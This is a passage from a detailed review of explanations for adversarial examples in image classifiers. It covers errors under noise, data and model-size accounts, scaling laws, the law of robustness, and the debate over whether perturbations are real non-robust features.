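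Shafahi and colleagues argue that more complex images make classifiers easier to fool. They compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values, with networks trained on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56, which have 3,136. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attributed this at least partly to a lower limit on how robust any classifier can be on CIFAR-10, because varied photographs spread out more than digits do and therefore have a smaller U. The experiment rules out the number of pixels as the cause, but it cannot show that the limit is lower, because it measured only two kinds of trained network, and the half-space estimates put the limit for CIFAR-10 far above what any network has reached.

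The prediction that more pixels mean more vulnerability held under standard training but not under strong adversarial training. Even the result under standard training does not support the concentration account, because that account sets limits for every classifier, and adding pixels by copying existing ones does not change those limits.

### Errors in random noise

The account works better for noisy images than for clean ones. Image classifiers make many more mistakes than people do on pictures with added random noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that these mistakes and adversarial examples are the same phenomenon.

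Suppose that each pixel value receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, and that the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of one image wrong. If the decision boundary near the image is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, d is 0.23. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the noise moves an image by about 5.54. A classifier that is right on 99% of noisy copies can still have an error 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. In three dimensions, the same noise would move a point by only 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error.

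Ford's team tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used a many-step attack to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. Adversarial examples were therefore about as close to the test images as the networks' error rates under noise would suggest, and a strangely shaped boundary wasn't needed to explain them.

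For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula roughly predicted the distance to one kind of error but not to the nearest error. The network labelled 0.1% of copies with noise of σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack aimed at any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, which noise at that level had not revealed.

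The formula assumes a flat boundary, so its success also fits the linearity account and the view that boundaries pass close to the data. A second result from the same paper holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that half of the noisy copies of an image lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Concentration applies here because the noise follows a normal distribution, even though photographs do not. Ford's team measured these distances for five networks and found them close to the maximum that the inequality allows. These networks could therefore become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise, as on Gilmer's spheres.

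The theorem does not extend to the clean image at the centre of the noise, which is an untypical point about 5.54 away from its noisy copies. For clean images, the link between noise and attacks is looser. Training on noisy images mainly increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate, while adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the formula, and its errors were further away than its mistakes in noise implied. The prediction that errors in noise reveal the distance to the nearest error was therefore partly correct. It works well for most images on standard networks, but less well on networks trained to resist attack.

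## Too little data and too small a model

The half-space estimates leave room for CIFAR-10 classifiers far more robust than any that researchers have trained. Training may fail to produce them because it uses too few examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified almost every training image correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images, compared with about 87% of test images without an attack. The network was therefore flexible enough to be robust on the images it had trained on. On MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was small, with a robust accuracy of around 90%.

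### The Gaussian model

Schmidt's team used a simple model of data to show that robust classification can require many more examples than ordinary classification, whatever the training method. An input with d values belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 and has the form

x = yθ + σz

Here θ is the centre of the positive class and −θ is the centre of the negative class. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, so its length is about √d. The vector z is standard normal noise, and σ, the size of the noise, is a small constant times d^(1/4).

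A single training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability. Robust accuracy is more expensive. If the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget ε of at most 1/4, about ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning method has an expected robust error of at least

(1 − 1/d)/2

which is almost as bad as giving the same answer every time. Both thresholds leave out constants that do not depend on d.

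The upper threshold follows from Goodfellow's arithmetic. Suppose a linear classifier's weights are the average of n training examples, each multiplied by its label. This average is θ plus leftover noise of about σ/√n in each weight. On a new input, θ contributes about d to the score. With n = 1, the noise changes the score by about σ²√d, which is a small fraction of d, so the classifier is usually right. But an attacker can align a perturbation with the noise in every weight and shift the score by about εdσ/√n. This shift is smaller than d only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is a constant times ε²√d.

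Unlike the linearity account, this explanation gives a reason why training would produce weights that an attacker can exploit. With few training examples, the weights contain a lot of noise.

The lower threshold applies to every learning method, including nonlinear ones. After n examples, the best possible estimate of θ has values of about √(n/(σ² + n)). If the largest of these values is below ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one. This removes everything the training data revealed about the difference between the classes, so no classifier can do better than chance. The same perturbation works on every input of a class and against every classifier, so the model is also consistent with adversarial examples transferring between networks.

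The clean error in this model can be close to zero while the robust error stays near one half. Schmidt's result, unlike Gilmer's bound for spheres, therefore doesn't depend on a classifier's ordinary mistakes. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Bhagoji's team later extended the gap to other norms.

For CIFAR-10, √d is √3,072, or about 55. It would be wrong to conclude that robust classification of CIFAR-10 needs 55 times as many images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues restate the result for problems in which ordinary classification already takes n₀ examples. Robust classification then takes more by a factor of about

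ε²√(d/n₀)

leaving constants aside. With ε = 1/2, the upper limit in their version, this factor is above 1 only if n₀ is below 192. Ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10 need far more images than that, so the formula predicts no gap there. The theorem proves that a large gap can exist, but it doesn't give the size of the gap for photographs.

### A prediction about black-and-white images

Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a second model, in which every value is either +1 or −1. Each class has a fixed pattern of these values, and each value of an input matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. As in the first model, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs many more to be robust. A nonlinear classifier doesn't need the extra examples, because it can first round every value to +1 or −1, which undoes any perturbation with ε below 1, and then classify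 the result as usual.

The team predicted that a rounding step would reduce the number of images needed for robust classification on MNIST, because MNIST images are nearly black and white, but would not help on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. To test this, they replaced a network's first layer with two fixed filters. One outputs zero for any pixel value below ε, and the other for any value below 1 − ε.

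Both predictions were correct. On MNIST, the networks with filters reached good robust accuracy with significantly fewer training images. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, adding the filters gave nearly the best robustness then known, with no other change to the design or training. On CIFAR-10, the filters made no significant difference.

Flat filters can mask gradients, but on a black pixel their output cannot change within the perturbation budget, so most of the robustness should be genuine. The result also fits other accounts, since de Alfaro's RBFI units rely on the same difference in pixel value between ink and paper. Only the saving in training images is specific to Schmidt's account.

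### Adding real images

The account mainly predicts that extra training images will raise robust accuracy, even where clean accuracy has almost stopped improving. Schmidt's team trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They needed significantly more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

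CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so training on more required new ones. Two teams independently found that the new images do not need labels. A robust classifier must give the same answer for an image and every permitted alteration of it, and a trainer can encourage this without knowing the right answer. Carmon's team took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 comes, leaving out any close to CIFAR-10 test images. The team trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to guess labels for the new ones, and then adversarially trained a second network on both sets.

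Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, used nearly the same method. In one experiment they kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated 32,000 others as unlabelled. In another they added unlabelled images from the Tiny Images dataset to the full training set.

| Study | Extra images | Data set and budget | Robust accuracy without them | Robust accuracy with them |
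|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 from Tiny Images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 531,000 with labels removed | SVHN, 4/255 | 75.3% | 86.0% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 32,000 with labels removed | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.5% | 54.1% |
| Uesato and colleagues | Pictures from Tiny Images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.58% | 56.30% |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the attacks and starting points differ. In both experiments with labels removed, restoring the true labels raised robust accuracy only slightly, from 86.0% to 86.4% on SVHN and from 54.1% to 55.5% on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the proof by Uesato's team that one labelled example is enough in the Gaussian model if the learner also has about ε²√d unlabelled ones.

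Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains, because Carmon's team also measured guaranteed accuracy. They used randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer and calculates how far an attacker would have to move the image to change that answer. At 2/255, the extra images raised guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

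Two teams, using two data sets, therefore confirmed the main prediction. This result gives the account only modest support, because few rival accounts imply that more data would not help adversarial training. The more specific claim that the need for data grows as √d has not been tested on photographs. Enlarging pictures by copying pixels would not test it, because each added value in the Gaussian model has its own noise.

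### Images from a generator

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues obtained a similar gain without collecting new photographs (*Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, 2021). They trained a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into pictures in many small steps, on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. They labelled the generated pictures with an ordinary classifier, then adversarially trained a network on a mixture of real and generated pictures. Robust accuracy reached 66.10%, compared with 57.14% for the previous best without outside data and 65.87% for the best with real outside images.

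Even crude generated images improved robustness. The team fitted a normal distribution to the 5,000 images in each class and drew 100,000 blurry samples from each distribution. Training on 80% real images and 20% blurry samples raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

Zekai Wang and colleagues used a better diffusion model in 2023, and their network had a robust accuracy of 70.69%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which reused their generated images, reports that the diffusion model was also trained only on CIFAR-10's training set and that 70% of the images in each pass were generated.

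More training images raised robust accuracy, as predicted. But the generated images came from a program trained only on the original 50,000, so they added no new information about what cats and lorries look like. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Their network reached 47%, and Wang's reached 70.69% starting from the same photographs. This weakens the account, because much of the shortfall in 2018 must have come from how training used the images rather than from a lack of information in them.

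A defender of this account can reply that the generator adds prior knowledge that a classifier lacks, because its design favours smooth, locally consistent pictures. In the Gaussian model, a learner with the right prior knowledge about θ would also need fewer examples. This reply is consistent with the theorem but changes the account, because classifiers could then lack either enough images or good enough assumptions about images.

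### A scaling law for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted one to adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

L is the combined loss on clean and attacked versions of the test images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. The third term, E′, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

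Both B′ and E′ depend on how realistic the generated images are. The team measured this by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that is zero for a perfect match. They set

B′ = B(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E(1 + FID)^η

and estimated A, B, E and the four exponents from runs with networks of 6 to 316 million parameters and 5 to 100 million images. The fitted formula then accurately predicted the loss for two generators that the team had not used in the fit.

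The formula implies that, with good generated images, network size and data should grow at about the same rate. Wang's network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation spent on training it. A network of 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, scored 71.59%, about a point higher. The team then trained a larger network on 300 million different generated images, showing it 500 million in all, along with some of the original photographs. Its clean accuracy was 93.68% and its robust accuracy was 73.71%.

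The gains from adding data shrink quickly. With 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the network still failed on about a quarter of the attacked test images. In the Gaussian model, robust error drops to 1% once the number of examples passes the threshold. Robust error on real data has not dropped so abruptly, although generated images are an imperfect substitute for the independent samples the theorem assumes.

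The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful chips of the time. The team's largest run used a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extends the fitted curve by a factor of nearly a billion in computation. It also assumes the same family of networks and training method, so it estimates only the gains from scaling, not those from a better method.

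A better method has already helped a little. Sajjad Amini and colleagues set the current record of 75.28%, listed in Bunzel's July 2026 compilation, with a network of the same design as Bartoldson's best. They raised its robustness with MeanSparse, a step applied after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. The newest network in RobustBench at the time of the compilation dated from 2024, so progress on this benchmark had slowed or stopped.

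### What people see in attacked images

Bartoldson's team wanted to know whether the ceiling came from their formula or from the test itself. An attack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members, who had no time limit, and GPT-4 tried to classify these altered images. The three people then classified the originals.

The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images. Assuming they would have correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the formula predicts. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

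The team judged 727 of the altered images to be invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49% and the people's estimated accuracy was 96.46%.

These figures are rough because the three participants all belonged to the research team and nobody designed the perturbations to fool them. The share of invalid images also doesn't depend on the perturbation budget alone. Attacks on a standard network produce noise that people ignore, while attacks on a robust network have to change the visible content. Attacks on a more robust network might therefore produce more invalid images.

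Still, the study undermines the common assumption that a change within the 8/255 budget never alters what a picture shows. For this network, the assumption failed on about 7% of test images, so some of the errors that researchers have tried to explain are not errors in any useful sense. On about another 19% of test images, the network failed although the picture was still valid.

### More data without adversarial training

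All these experiments used the extra images for adversarial training. The Gaussian model implies that adversarial training should not be necessary, because the classifier in Schmidt's theorem becomes robust with enough ordinary training examples. That classifier is a plain average of the examples.

Carmon and colleagues ran the corresponding test on CIFAR-10. They gave the same 500,000 extra images to a network with standard training, and its clean accuracy rose to 96.4%, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0%. An adversarially trained network given the same images had reached 62.5% robust accuracy. The implication therefore failed at this scale. Far more images might help, or the standard network may have become more robust to perturbations much smaller than 8/255, which this test could not detect. But a shortage of images cannot explain the difference between 0% and 62.5%, because both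 networks had the same images.

A much larger comparison at first appears to show that more data helps under ordinary training too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing vision networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong once they are altered. On average, this rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data.

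Their attacks changed colours at random, laid geometric patterns over the picture, inserted other objects, or used blurred, noisy and artistic versions. None of these attacks used the network's gradient or limited the size of the change. Networks can resist such alterations and still fail completely against a small perturbation designed to fool them.

The effect of data was also hard to separate from the effect of network size, because larger networks are usually trained on more data. When Zimmerli's team fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a fall of only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in parameters accounted for 12.5. Data quality also mattered. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had a lower attack success rate than networks trained on about 155 times as many. The study therefore gives little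 support to the idea that large data sets alone produce robustness. It does not test robustness within a perturbation budget.

Mathematicians have also constructed cases in which extra data make an adversarially trained classifier worse in one respect. In 2020, Lin Chen, Yifei Min and colleagues proved for Schmidt's Gaussian and binary models that more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard classifiers. In a companion paper the same year, Min, Chen and Amin Karbasi showed that the effect depends on the attacker's strength. More data help against a weak attacker but soon hurt against a strong one. If the attacker's strength is in between, more data can help, then hurt, then help again.

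A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker's budget is larger than the true difference between the classes in every input value. Robust training should then give each value a weight of zero, since the attacker can always cancel its contribution. With few examples, some differences look larger than they are, so the classifier keeps some weights that are useful on clean inputs. With more examples, the estimates improve and those weights go to zero. These results concern clean accuracy, so they do not contradict the finding that extra images raise robust accuracy. They also show that more data cannot help if the budget is too large for the task.

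### How large a network must be

The second half of the account is that the network is too small. A simple boundary may be enough to separate two sets of images, but one that also keeps its distance from every image may have to bend more and so need more parameters. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by adversarially training networks of increasing size. Robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10%, the level of random guessing, to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then rose slowly to about 95% at 3 million, as Bubeck and Sellke (2021) recount in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. On MNIST, robust classification did need a larger network than ordinary classification, as the account predicted.

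Bubeck and Sellke offered a theorem to explain why. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which a function's output changes as its input moves. Take n training examples with d values each and a network with p parameters. The labels must contain some unpredictable noise, with variance σ². If the network's squared error on the training data is below σ² by a margin t, then with high probability

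Lip(f) ≥ (t/σ) √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. A network with about n parameters can fit the data, but its output must change steeply somewhere, at a rate of about √d. A smooth fit, with a rate that does not grow with d, needs about nd parameters.

The proof uses concentration of measure. Suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1, and take a single function with Lipschitz constant L. If the inputs are concentrated, the function's output is close to its average for almost all of them. It therefore cannot be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, and the rarer of the two has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p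 must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

The law applies only to a network that fits its training data closely enough to fit some of the noise, so it may not apply to one that stops training earlier. Its condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a network with more than nd parameters may still be fragile if training doesn't find the smooth fit. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* extends the result to data that are not concentrated in the way the original proof requires.

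Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry's MNIST results, in a discussion they call highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is 47 million, far more parameters than the networks needed. But handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires about 1 to 10 million parameters. The networks needed 200,000 to 3 million. The law's estimate is closer than that of the traditional rule of one parameter per example, which gives tens of thousands.

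This match was made after the fact, since Mądry's results were several years old, and the effective dimension could be chosen within a factor of ten. Even with that freedom, the networks at the lower end of the observed range had fewer parameters than the law requires. The law also concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness, while Mądry measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

The constants matter too. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves a version of the law with every constant written out. It requires

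nt² ≥ 4,096 log(16/δ)

where δ is the chance that the result fails. For 60,000 images and δ = 5%, the margin t must be at least 0.63. Bubeck and Sellke put the noise in MNIST at a couple of per cent, and t cannot exceed the noise variance, so this version says nothing about MNIST. A sharper proof might have better constants, but for now the theorem supports the general trend and not the specific numbers.

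Bubeck and Sellke made a forecast for ImageNet, which has about 14 million images of about 200,000 values each. They guessed that the effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than the number of values per image, and concluded that good robust networks would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had between 100 million and a billion, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet classifiers might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

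The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's compilation has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12% at a budget of 4/255. It is a Swin-L, which has 197 million parameters according to Zimmerli and colleagues, at least 50 times fewer than the forecast requires. Whether the network counts against the forecast depends on what "good" means, which Bubeck and Sellke did not define. It fails on 38% of images at half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so it hardly solves the problem, but it shows that substantial robustness is possible well below 10 billion parameters. The forecast remains untested, because a proper test would need either a much better network of the present size or a robustly trained one with tens of billions of parameters.

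The forecast also depends heavily on the guess about dimension. One of the studies that Bubeck and Sellke cite for MNIST's effective dimension puts ImageNet's at about 40. With that figure, nd is about 560 million parameters, less than three times the size of the Swin-L, so size would no longer be a convincing explanation for the model's remaining errors.

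## Perturbations as real but fragile signs of the class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a standard network is vulnerable because it has learned its task well, rather than because of defects that better training might remove, such as overfitting, scarce data or a small network. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so the network uses these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change. A perturbation that makes a network call a dog a cat would then add patterns that occur in real pictures of cats.

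### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas's team define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature's usefulness is its average agreement with the label:

E[y f(x)]

Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

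E[ min over δ of y f(x + δ) ]

A useful, non-robust feature has positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness.

Suppose two equally common classes differ in shape and in a faint checkerboard pattern. The shape feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of images, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In one class, the checkerboard usually raises half of the pixel values by one level out of 255 and lowers the other half, and in the other class the arrangement is usually reversed. The checkerboard feature is also +1 or −1 and matches the label on 95% of images, so its usefulness is 0.9.

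An attacker who may change every value by two levels can shift the checkerboard feature by 2, but perhaps the shape feature by only 0.3. Their robust usefulness is −1.1 and 0.5, respectively. If a classifier adds the two features, an image of class +1 on which both are right gets a score of 2. The attacker can lower that score to −0.3, whereas a score based on shape alone would fall only from 1 to 0.7. Standard training does not favor shape, because the checkerboard is more useful on unaltered images.

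Ilyas's team also analysed a case that involves no overfitting. Two classes follow normal distributions with opposite centres and the same variances, and the learner knows both distributions exactly. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by μ/σ², where μ is the class centre in that direction and σ² is the variance.

Suppose the class centres are at ±1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and at ±0.1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40. Using both directions instead of only the first raises accuracy from 84.1% to 98.7%, but a step of 0.125 from a class centre now reaches the boundary. This is the tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described, except that the tilt comes from real information about the classes.

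For small budgets, and in a slightly simplified version of the problem, Ilyas's team proved that adversarial training keeps the true centres but replaces each variance with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ shrinks as the budget grows. If λ is 10, the weight of 40 drops to about 0.85. The distance from a class centre to the boundary rises to 0.77, and accuracy falls to 86.4%.

### Training on relabelled images

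If perturbations contain real signs of the target class, a new network should be able to learn the classes from perturbations alone. Ilyas's team tested this using a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with standard training on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class, used 100 gradient steps to alter the image until the network gave that answer, and labelled the altered image with the target class. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per colour value if spread evenly, so to a person the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these images only and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

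They chose the targets in two ways. The random scheme gives each image a random target. The fixed scheme gives every image of a class the next class on the list, so all cats get the target "deer" and all dogs get "frog". They repeated both schemes on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, and limited the perturbations there to an ℓ2 norm of 3.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet test images |
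|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random scheme | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks also scored 55% (random scheme) and 44% (fixed scheme) on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of test photographs that another team collected.

The ImageNet figures are less clear evidence than the CIFAR-10 ones. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test set has equally many pictures of each category. The relabelled training sets don't favour that answer, since the random scheme makes all nine labels equally common and the fixed scheme labels the dogs as cats. Still, 64.4% is less impressive than it looks because it is not far above 58%.

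### Leaked robust features

The fixed scheme is the stricter test, because under the random scheme a network can also learn from robust features. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can shift it by 0.1. Under the random scheme, the feature at first has no relation to the new labels. The attack then raises it by 0.1 on images labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 on images labelled "dog". A new network can learn this weak correlation and apply it to ordinary images, where the feature is 1 or −1.

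With only these two classes, the fixed scheme labels every dog "cat". After the attack the feature is −0.9 on those images, so a network that relied on it would misclassify ordinary test images.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured leakage on CIFAR-10. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, trained a new linear classifier on those features alone, and tested it on ordinary images. It scored 23.5% after training on the random set and 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed set. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas's result was 87.9% on ImageNet and 63.3% on CIFAR-10, so leakage could explain a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison suggests. Goh also called his estimate a weak lower bound, because a robust deep network might have features that leak more. For the fixed scheme, he concluded that non-robust features plausibly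 account for most of the accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the concern and said it was one of their main reasons for designing the fixed scheme.

With ten classes, however, the design of the fixed scheme does not rule out leakage. For example, a feature might be 1 for cats and 0 for the other nine classes, and an attack might be able to shift it by 0.2. The feature is robust, since cats stay at 0.8 or above and everything else stays at 0.2 or below. Under the fixed scheme, birds are labelled "cat" and have a value of 0.2. Images with other labels average about 0.09, because the real cats, at 0.8, are only one class in nine. The feature is therefore higher on average for images labelled "cat", and a network could learn the correct link between the feature and cats.

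Ilyas's team ran a control experiment to test this possibility. They rebuilt the fixed set, this time computing the perturbations on an adversarially trained network so that the attack changed robust features as much as the size limit allowed. A new network trained on this set scored 5.8% on ordinary test images. It scored 65.5% when they counted the next class on the list as the correct answer, so it had learned to link the visible objects with their wrong labels. With perturbations from the standard network, the corresponding scores were 43.7% and 16.2%. Leaked robust features therefore cannot explain the main result.

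As predicted, networks can learn the classes from perturbations. Gradient masking is not a concern here because the test measured accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Eric Wallace raised a different objection in the same discussion, which the online journal Distill published in August 2019. He suggested that the new network was copying the old one, which is called distillation, and showed that networks can learn from other mislabelled data too. In one of his experiments, a network learned about handwritten digits from pictures of clothing.

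Engstrom and colleagues replied that the result also holds when the new network has a different design, so it cannot be copying the old network's weights. Copying the old network's features would agree with their hypothesis, because a network that copied features that do not predict the class would score poorly on new images. Their reply establishes that the copied features are predictive, but not that people would find them as separate patterns in the photographs without a trained network to pick them out.

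Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer provided evidence that avoids this problem, because it relies on a signal that no trained network had to create. They showed that networks can learn to classify images from only the high-frequency part, the fine detail that looks meaningless to people.

### A data set of robust features

Ilyas's team also predicted that standard training would produce a robust network if the training images contained only robust features. To build such images from CIFAR-10, they treated the values in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network as the robust features. For each training image, they took another image at random, adjusted its pixels until its values in that layer matched those of the original, and gave it the original's label. Features that the robust network did not use should then have no relation to the label, because they came from the random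 starting image.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network. The table shows the results of standard training on each set, plus two rows for comparison.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
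| Standard, robust-feature set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Starting from random noise instead of images raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.5 to 29.40%. The same procedure with a standard network gave no robustness, so rebuilding the images cannot be the cause of the robustness. Attacks with up to 2,500 gradient steps lowered robust accuracy by no more than two points.

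Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network trained on the robust-feature set kept 18.93% accuracy, close to Ilyas's figure. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it kept 12.37%, but this budget allows larger perturbations, with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.87.

Ordinary data augmentation also raised robust accuracy in the ℓ2 test, from 8.24% without it to 20.76% with random flips, crops and colour changes. Li's team point out that this may explain why Nikolaos Tsilivis, Jingtong Su and Julia Kempe, who did not use augmentation, reported in 2022 that the set gave no robustness under AutoAttack.

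The prediction was partly correct. Changing only the training images gave some real robustness, which contradicts any claim that a particular optimiser or network design always produces fragile classifiers. But even the better version recovered less than half of the robust accuracy of the network that supplied the features. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the shortfall to overfitting on the new set and to differences between its images and ordinary ones. At the smaller budget, the network's robust accuracy was 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on new images made in the same way and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Some of the missing robustness may also depend on how a network combines features, which no selection of training images would supply.

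### Perturbations that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using features that other networks share. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network while also lowering the loss of ten others on the image's correct class:

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the correct class, and f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks, which had the same design but different random starting points. The resulting image should fool f without affecting the others. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained network and used them to repeat the fixed relabelling experiment.

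| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a new network in the same way | Relabelled training: correct class | Relabelled training: next class on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

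The last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images. Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned to link each visible object with its wrong label, and learned almost nothing that helped on ordinary test images.

These perturbations are bugs in the sense that they exploit a quirk of one network, but they may also contain features. Lowering the other networks' loss on the correct class can add faint patterns of that class, which would strengthen the link between the object and the wrong label. This could partly explain why the score in the last column is so much higher for Nakkiran's attack than for the ordinary one.

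The table also limits a claim by Engstrom and colleagues that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. Their evidence is that the correct class won by 43.7% to 16.2% in their own fixed experiment. In Nakkiran's repetition with ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, the visible object won by 40.4% to 23.7%. Which kind of feature a network relies on more seems to depend on the attack and the training set-up, although 23.7% is still well above chance.

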